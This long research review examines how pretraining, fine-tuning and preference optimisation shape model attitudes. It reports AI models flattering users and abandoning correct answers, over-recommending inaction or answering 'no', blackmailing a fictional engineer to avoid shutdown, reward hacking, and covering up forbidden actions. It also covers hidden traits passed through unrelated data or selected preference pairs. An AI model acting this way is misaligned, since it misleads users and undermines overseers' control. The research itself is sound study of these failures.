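The two studies' results are consistent, given what their preference pairs contained. Every DPO pair in Liu and colleagues' experiment set one group's opinion against the other's, as in Bhatia and colleagues' artificial data, so DPO had a strong signal to amplify. Public preference data rarely contain such a contrast. DPO can therefore exaggerate an opinion, but in ordinary training it mostly preserves what the model learned in SFT.

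This makes the choice of SFT data, such as OLMo 3's left-leaning selection, especially important. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for its much larger Gemini models, where most safety-relevant properties came from pretraining and SFT combined, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this and did not claim that it holds for other companies' models.

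### Passing on an opinion through unrelated data

Developers often train a small student model on the answers of a larger teacher model, a practice called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether a teacher's opinions pass to the student when the training data contain no opinions.

The researchers used pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models with opposite leanings as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three sets: puzzles about what a sentence refers to, exam questions and school mathematics problems. The researchers trained three smaller models, the students, on the answers and then gave them the opinion questions. The students of the two teachers differed, on average, in the same direction as the teachers for every kind of task, student model and teacher training path.

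| | Gap on covered questions (points) | Gap on new questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B students | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B students | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B students | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The transfer is small, between 2% and 9% of the teachers' gap on the covered questions. Some of it may come from a habit of choosing certain numbers. On the sentence puzzles, the share of questions that teachers answered with "1" ranged from 13% to 95%, although "1" was correct about half the time. But the exam questions had lettered options and the mathematics problems had written solutions, so number habits cannot easily explain the whole effect.

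Cloud and colleagues had earlier found a more striking case, called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls, for example, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and trained a student model on the remaining numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often. The effect appeared when the two models had the same starting weights, but not when they came from different base models.

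*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely mechanism. The researchers found that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which also slightly alters the numbers it writes. A student trained on those numbers learns nearly the same shift and, with it, the love of the animal. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote, the students acquired almost none of the preference. The same direction has a different meaning in a model with different weights. For instance, shifting OLMo toward a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with that trait had written.

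The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when the opening instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when the researchers left the instructions out. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all of the model's weights instead of training LoRA adapters, small add-ons often used to save computing power.

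In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that subliminal learning requires neither LoRA nor shared starting weights. Working mostly with Pythia models of 160 million weights, they trained thousands of students and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% passed this test, with a median rise of 35 percentage points in the animal's probability. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% passed, and the median rise among them was 0.8 points. Transfer between different models occurs but is usually far weaker. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after training so long that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text.

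Capabilities may be harder to pass between different models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student got better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a teacher that was built on the same model and was good at the task. A Nemotron student, from a different model family, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

The weak transfer in Liu and colleagues' experiment fits the results of Tang and colleagues, since no student was the same model as its teacher. But the OLMo students took on more of the teachers' preference than the Llama students did, even though the teachers were also Llama models, so similarity between the models cannot be the only factor. Liu and colleagues also kept the teachers' wrong answers, which may carry information about a teacher that correct ones do not.

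Selected preference pairs can carry a hidden trait between models more reliably than number sequences do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that picks the pairs in an existing dataset that best fit a secret instruction, even though they appear unrelated to it. Training on these pairs with DPO strengthened the intended trait in the model used to pick them and in four unrelated models. The method left the answers unchanged, so the trait came entirely from which pairs it picked.

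## Moral advice: favouring inaction and siding with the person who asks

The two chatbot answers that a rater compares differ more often in how cautious they are, or in how far they agree with the user, than in their views on immigration, which are seldom opposed. If raters' preferences shape any of a model's attitudes, they should shape its caution and its tendency to agree with users.

Researchers have measured two such attitudes in models that give moral advice. Omission bias is the judgment that harm from acting is worse than equal harm from not acting. Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear. People show both, but in most direct comparisons models show them more strongly.

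### Doing nothing and answering "no"

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave the same 22 problems to 285 people from a representative US sample and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen problems were dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water during a drought.

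In the dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that this held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so respect for rules cannot explain the difference.

The gap was largest in questions about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. Models were generally more altruistic than people, so their preferences for altruism and inaction probably opposed each other when helping required action and reinforced each other when it didn't. If the two preferences were equally strong and multiplied the odds, each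 would multiply them by about 11.5. They would cancel in the first case and combine to odds of about 132 to 1, or 99.25%, in the second.

In a second study, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that the same choice meant answering "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. Most of the models leaned toward "no", so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?" (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers judge whether the poster was in the wrong. The average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

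These models therefore amplified a human attitude, omission bias, relative to the participants. Their habit of answering "no" has no clear human counterpart. Other details of a question's format may also affect their answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments.

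### Where the preference for inaction comes from

Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both strongly, while the base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed neither.

The base model is weak evidence by itself, because base models' erratic answers can hide a bias. Centaur is better evidence because it was also fine-tuned, but on people's choices instead of a chatbot's answers, and it did not acquire the biases. This suggests that the content of chatbot training caused them, rather than the pretraining text. However, the comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference optimisation.

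Maier, one of the researchers, attributes the problem to what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. Raters could easily miss the problem because they normally judge answers to one question at a time. Advising one person not to report a colleague may look prudent, and so may advising another not to withdraw a report. Only someone who reads both answers would see the contradiction. Training a model to decline dangerous requests might also teach it a general habit of saying "no", though both this explanation and Maier's are guesses.

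### Newer tests of omission bias

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in one case and die in the other, so its answers favour inaction rather than a particular outcome.

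| Model | "No" to both versions | "Yes" to both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% |

The larger model had the lower rate in all three families where the researchers compared sizes. But we can't tell from these figures whether the bias has shrunk since the earlier study. GPT-4o, one of the four models in that study, has the lowest rate in the table, so the two tests evidently measure different things. The new test had no human participants, and answering "no" always means inaction, so the test can't separate omission bias from a general tendency to say "no". The researchers also kept only dilemmas on which five simulated moral philosophers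 disagreed. The average rate for the five supplementary models, which include Claude, Grok and GPT-4o, was 17% on these dilemmas and 7.5% on a random sample of all the usable ones.

Asking the eight main models to think step by step cut their average rate from 30% to 14%, although the share of double "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%. When models had to give a tentative answer before considering the opposite case, the average rate instead rose to 40%, perhaps because they then defended their first "no".

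### Raters who prefer agreement

Early work on sycophancy dealt mostly with facts. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user challenged its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

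The researchers then wrote answers to 266 popular misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a sycophantic answer to a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favoured the sycophantic answers, because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections gave no reasons. The reward model usually preferred corrections that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Human raters were also less reliable on the harder misconceptions.

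### Endorsing what users have done

Personal advice can't be checked against a set of correct answers, so later studies compared models with human advisers. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test that measures how far an answer protects the user's self-image. Across eight models and 3,027 requests for advice, models offered emotional reassurance in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60%.

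In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what the user had done. Human advisers did so in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 47 percentage points higher. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions described in a set of statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as deception.

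In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the gap between how often models and people endorsed users' conduct at 49%. A chart reproduced by The Decoder shows that the gaps are in percentage points above the human rate, from 38 for Mistral-7B to 55 for a Llama model. The models therefore endorsed users' conduct more than twice as often as people did.

The human advisers may have been unusually blunt, since they were professional columnists and upvoted Reddit commenters addressing strangers in public. The rates also exclude answers without an explicit position, which left only 885 of the 3,027 answers for the median model.

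On 2,000 AITA posts whose writers people had judged at fault, the models cleared the writer 51% of the time, compared with 0% for people. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the human figure is zero only as a result of the researchers selecting posts with an at-fault verdict. A second group of readers would surely have cleared some of the writers.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how this advice affects people. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. With imagined conflicts, the effects were 62% and 28%. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes five further studies with 3,075 people, including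 one that followed users over time to see whether such advice changed their attitudes to their relationships.

In both earlier experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A company that trains on its users' ratings would therefore tend to select for sycophancy, even without intending to.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

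Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI, which withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after public complaints that it was sycophantic. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and users in a trial seemed to like the update.

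The episode is close to a natural experiment, since OpenAI changed the rewards and the attitude of a widely used model shifted within weeks. The ratings also came from the people being flattered, whereas the raters in Sharma and colleagues' experiment judged answers to somebody else's misconception. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the ratings.

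### How much preference training adds

In ordinary preference data, the reward for agreement is small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, with the rest tied. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true. One exception was in Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

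A small preference could still have a large effect. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the HH-RLHF pairs. Under the formula for DPO's ideal odds, with β = 0.1, a model that starts evenly divided would end up favouring the agreeable answer by

(0.59 / 0.41)¹⁰ ≈ 38 to 1.

This assumes that the answers differ in no other way. Real answers also differ in accuracy, length and style, so the push toward agreement should be much weaker.

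Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models for sycophancy after each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers on two of their tests. On the opinion test, which measures whether a model agrees with views the user has stated, 50% would be neutral.

| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Final |
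|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELEPHANT: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT: OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Most of the increase came before preference optimisation. On a third test, which measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, all three models did this less often after SFT than at the base stage. In SmolLM3, however, an extra round of training before SFT had cut the rate to 24.5%, and SFT raised it to 53.4%. Preference optimisation raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase, in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable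 answers, which does not directly use raters' preferences.

The pretraining text explains some of the sycophancy. Base models already agreed with users' opinions about 72% of the time, although this may not be deference. In ordinary documents, someone who introduces himself as a conservative usually goes on to express conservative views, so a good predictor would continue the text that way. Base models also accepted users' framing at a high rate, as people often do. But reassurance and indirectness rose sharply at SFT in all three families, so the pretraining text explains those poorly.

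Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activity that made its answers more or less sycophantic, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. On average, SFT examples activated it about as strongly as preference examples, but there were 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. For every model, the four datasets that activated the direction most strongly were SFT datasets, and those built around invented personas tended to activate it most.

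This evidence points to the developers who choose the example answers, rather than the raters, as the ones doing the selecting, but raters could still be the original source. Stronger models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had themselves been through preference training. A tendency to agree could have passed from raters to a large model, and then to a small model trained to imitate it. In a preliminary check, a dataset of human-written answers activated the sycophancy direction less than either the SFT or the preference data did, which fits that account.

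### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Open flattery has declined in at least one line of models. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites tests in which Kirgis and colleagues scored the intensity of overt praise in long conversations. The average score fell from 1.98 for GPT-4o to 0.77 for GPT-5 through OpenAI's developer interface, and from 1.66 to 0.78 in the ChatGPT app.

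Less obvious forms of sycophancy persist, much as covert prejudice outlasted overt prejudice. Klem and Peters tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on parts of the ELEPHANT benchmark, and generally found more sycophancy in the consumer apps than through the developer interfaces that most researchers use. The largest difference multiplied the odds of sycophancy by 7.56, which would turn a rate of 30% into about 76%. Studies that use only developer interfaces may therefore understate how much sycophancy the public encounters.

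One of their measures gives a model two accounts of the same AITA conflict, one from each side, and counts how often the model judges both writers not at fault. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of cases through the developer interface and 43% in the app, reversing the usual pattern. This measure does not depend on how harsh Reddit commenters are, but a bias towards answering "no" could inflate it, because "not the asshole" amounts to a "no". The models in Cheung and colleagues' study favoured "no" even where it flattered nobody. Having an uninvolved third person describe the conflict would be a useful control.

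Some of ELEPHANT's other measures may count warmth as approval. *FIGS* (2026) objects that ELEPHANT treats acknowledging a user's feelings as sycophancy, even if the answer then disagrees. Replies written to score as low as possible on ELEPHANT mostly failed *FIGS*'s own test of whether an answer offers an appropriate amount of validation.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only agreement with claims that should have been corrected or challenged. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised this agreement by about seven percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised it, even when it came from a different user.

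## What human text says about AI, and how models then behave

A base model tends to continue the opening words of a self-described conservative with conservative opinions. A prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" may similarly bring out behavior that the training text associates with AI systems. Much of the text about AI is unflattering, including novels and films in which machines deceive or rebel, and research papers warning that real systems might.

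*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) suggests that training a model to predict a blog post about powerful AI having bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what developers and users want, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Alexander Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, calls the hypothesis still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

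Turner worries that a model treats the murderous computer in a story as a description of itself. This hypothesis is not quite about an attitude passing from text to model. Most such stories condemn the computer, so a model that learned only their attitude would disapprove of its behaviour.

Turner cited an analysis of which training passages had most influenced a model's statement that it would prefer to keep running. The top passage involved HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Bronson Schoen, commenting on Turner's post, noted that the next passage was about a man dying of thirst who faces a snake. A model may therefore learn about self-preservation from stories about people, and removing stories about AI would not change that.

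### A controlled pretraining experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each and varied the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed the 9.3% of the main pretraining data that was about AI or hostile non-human characters. Other models got the ordinary text plus documents written by language models, in which AI systems behave either well or badly when the stakes are high. These documents made up about 1% of the training text and imitated news articles, research papers, science fiction and other genres.

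The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, and none for the 1,503 based on textbooks.

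The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. "At the end" refers to a short extra stage of one billion tokens, half of them synthetic.

| Text about AI | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
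| Bad behaviour added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% |

A model that guessed would score 50%. So would one that always picked the first option, because each question appeared with its options in both orders. The model trained on ordinary web text scored close to 50% and had the strongest tendency to choose by position. Part of the 14-point improvement from filtering may therefore come from reducing that tendency. The filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the unfavourable text.

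Guessing cannot explain a score of 73.5% or 0.9%. Text about AI can change which action a model chooses, although the researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition.

### Whether uptake was proportional

The experiment cannot show whether models amplify how natural text portrays AI, because nobody counted how much of that text shows AI behaving badly. The 9.3% that the filter removed also includes general discussion of AI.

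The results do show that the models did not simply reproduce the mix of documents. Suppose the misaligned share of a model's answers matched the share of relevant documents that show misbehaviour. That share would be 44.7% in ordinary text. To dilute it to 9.2%, the documents about good behaviour would have to outnumber the original ones by about 3.86 to 1. Adding the same quantity of documents about bad behaviour should then have produced a rate of

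(0.447 + 3.86) / (1 + 3.86) ≈ 0.89.

The actual rate was 51%. When Tice and colleagues added documents throughout training, those about good behaviour moved the model about six times as far as those about bad behaviour. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that the rest of the corpus is mostly about people and generally favours honesty over deceit. It would then reinforce the documents about good behaviour and counteract those about bad behaviour.

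The timing of the documents also mattered, so counting them across the whole corpus is not enough to predict their effect. Adding them in an extra stage at the end of training changed the base models more than including them throughout, even though the extra stage used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

### How much survived post-training

All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, based on OLMo 3's recipe. When the prompt described the models as AI assistants, this training reduced the gap between the model trained on ordinary text and the one with good behaviour added throughout from 35.5 points to 28.6, so about 80% of the effect remained. Without that description in the prompt, about 60% remained.

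Documents about bad behaviour had a less lasting effect. They raised the base model's score by 29 points when they came at the end, but only 6.5 points of that remained. When they were present throughout, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, some text about badly behaved AI could make a finished assistant safer, contrary to the simplest version of the hypothesis.

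Post-training made the best-behaved models worse, by about 3 points when examples of good behaviour had been added throughout earlier training and by 13.5 points when they had been added at the end of it. The researchers attribute such declines to the safety examples used in post-training, which mostly concern users' harmful requests rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI itself.

Models can also score low without special documents. Under the same instruction, ordinary post-trained versions of OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B chose the misaligned action 13.0% and 13.6% of the time, close to the 12.4% for the model with good behaviour added throughout. The OLMo models' training differed in many other ways, including the use of reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues left out.

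### Documents that resemble the test

Each article question had thousands of documents written to match it, so a model could learn the answers to the test without otherwise changing much. The researchers' main evidence against this is that scores improved almost as much on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. That rules out memorised answers to particular questions. But a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and about the same kinds of risk, so the textbook questions are still fairly similar to the training documents.

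Tice and colleagues also added 881 million tokens of fiction featuring kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The fiction reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents about high-stakes situations did. They acknowledge that the main reason may be that the fiction resembled the test less. The documents barely changed scores on a test of general personality traits such as extraversion.

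The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in many other ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a more specific change to the text did prevent it. The narrow behaviour in that experiment was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Documents that broke the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour eliminated the wider misalignment. A model's learned ideas about the kind of character that cheats seem to affect how it behaves once it has learned to cheat.

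### Stories and a constitution for Claude

Anthropic has tried a similar approach on much larger models. In earlier tests, its Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of the model using tools to act for itself. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI.

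Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Safety training had apparently become tied to the Claude character, while the model still expected worse behavior from other AI characters. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger worries that the problem may get much worse once models see themselves as superhuman AI, which pretraining text seems to portray far more negatively.

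Kutasov and colleagues tried to change those expectations by training models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. They added stories in which AI characters act admirably and the narration explains why. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to discourage harmful behaviour.

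The researchers say the model most likely learned its low expectations of AI from science fiction. Their experiments added good stories without removing bad ones, so they do not establish this. Good examples could outweigh a tendency to blackmail whether the model learned it from stories about machines or from the many stories in which people blackmail each other.

Fiction helped here but did little in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Claude is far more capable than the model they used and may generalise better from a story to an unfamiliar decision. A blackmail scenario, with its characters and plot, is also much closer to fiction than a two-option question is. Stories may therefore affect behaviour in the scenario more, for the same reason that documents about high-stakes decisions affected answers to the two-option questions.

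### What failed to generalise

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to reduce misaligned behaviour by training the model on situations like those in the tests. They collected about 10,000 examples in which an AI could have done something unethical to further its goal but did not. The average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

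These gains were narrow. Training on test-like situations did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

A small set of conversations in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the AI only gave advice worked better. These conversations reduced misbehaviour on the tests by the same amount with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and they gave the best results in the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Claude wrote the training examples for another copy of itself, so some of its traits might also have passed through unrelated features of the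 text, as preferences did in number sequences. However, the effect of the rewriting suggests that the content of the examples caused most of the improvement.

A model can evidently learn a description of a good AI without fully applying it to itself. Even with the better methods, models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

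Seven months later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gave a less hopeful assessment of Anthropic's alignment training. He wrote that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey was judging training in general and did not test the effects of stories or constitutions. But Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so his assessment probably reflects experience with models trained that way. Kutasov and colleagues had also warned that their tests could miss harmful behaviour in other situations.

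### Whether to filter the text

Developers could remove text about misaligned AI from training data, but their models might lose useful knowledge. Raemon, a commenter on Turner's post, argued that people will want AI systems to help align more powerful ones, which requires understanding how alignment can fail. He also expected highly capable systems to work out deceptive strategies without having read about them.

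TurnTrout replied that repeated training on claims that AI deceives could strengthen a model's tendency to deceive, even if the model would eventually have learned about deception anyway. He said filtering isn't meant to keep the model ignorant, and compared it to training a model more on mathematics than on code, which doesn't hide the existence of code.

Tice and colleagues found that developers may not have to choose between a model that behaves well and one that knows about harmful actions. When documents showing good AI behaviour were added throughout training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 12.4% of the time without filtering and 10.6% with filtering. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model still learns what the harmful action is. The unfiltered models trained on them scored two to four percentage points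 lower, on average, on seven tests of general ability. The researchers would still consider filtering some technical material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because it could help a model work out when it is being monitored.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, feared that people would use the hypothesis to blame those who warn about AI. Turner then added a note asking developers to change how they train models rather than try to change what people say. He doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens. The pretraining experiment gives his doubt some support, because adding 5.5 billion tokens about badly behaved AI throughout training raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices by only six percentage points.

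## The range of opinions a model expresses

A model can match the majority opinion on a question without reflecting how much people disagree. For example, it might favour a policy in every answer when only 60% of people do. Researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that the model's answers to one prompt vary less than answers from the population it should represent.

Raters can cause mode collapse without favouring any opinion. The reason lies in the result that preference optimisation aims for.

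### What preference optimisation aims for

Preference optimisation weighs the reward r(y) that an answer y earns against the distance the model moves from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. For one prompt, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

The logarithm is positive for answers that have become more likely than in the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that increase. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

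At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That requires the expression in square brackets to have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If all answers receive the same reward, the formula gives every opinion the same share it had in the reference model. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by Δ, the formula multiplies its odds against the other by exp(Δ/β). With β = 0.1, a Δ of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 7.4 and turns an even split into 88/12. DPO's formula for the ideal odds gives the same result, with Δ measured by how often raters prefer one answer to the other.

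### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters reward answers for being typical. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after meeting them often, and that they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference typicality bias. They model it by splitting the reward into the answer's real merit and a bonus for being probable:

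r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y).

Here α is the weight that raters give to typicality. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β).

Among equally good answers, the last factor cancels out, leaving the reference model's probabilities raised to a power greater than 1. Suppose the reference model expresses three opinions in 60%, 30% and 10% of its answers, and raters think all three are equally good.

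| Power, 1 + α/β | Commonest opinion | Second opinion | Rarest opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no typicality bias) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% |

Raising the probabilities to a power of 2 has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, except that training builds the change into the weights. Both are conformity in the cultural evolution sense.

To test whether real raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured each answer's probability under two large base models. Raters gave the more probable answers higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other.

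This is good evidence that the bias exists, though some of it may reflect differences in quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a base model may well assign higher probability to the clearer one.

The size of the effect on a trained model is much less certain, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Taken literally, with β = 0.1 and α = 0.57, the formula would raise the probability of a one-token answer to the power of 6.7, and the 60% opinion would take 99% of the answers. For a 100-token answer, the total log-probability is 100 times the per-token average, so the power would be only about 1.06 and the three opinions would end up at roughly 61%, 29% and 9%.

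The formula favors probable wordings, which also may not express the most common opinion. Suppose 60% of the reference model's answers support a policy in six equally common wordings, and 40% oppose it in two. Each supporting wording then has a probability of 10%, and each opposing one 20%. At a power of 2, opposing answers rise to 57% of the total. Typicality bias could thus favor a minority that repeats a familiar slogan over a majority that argues in many different ways.

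### Asking for several answers at once

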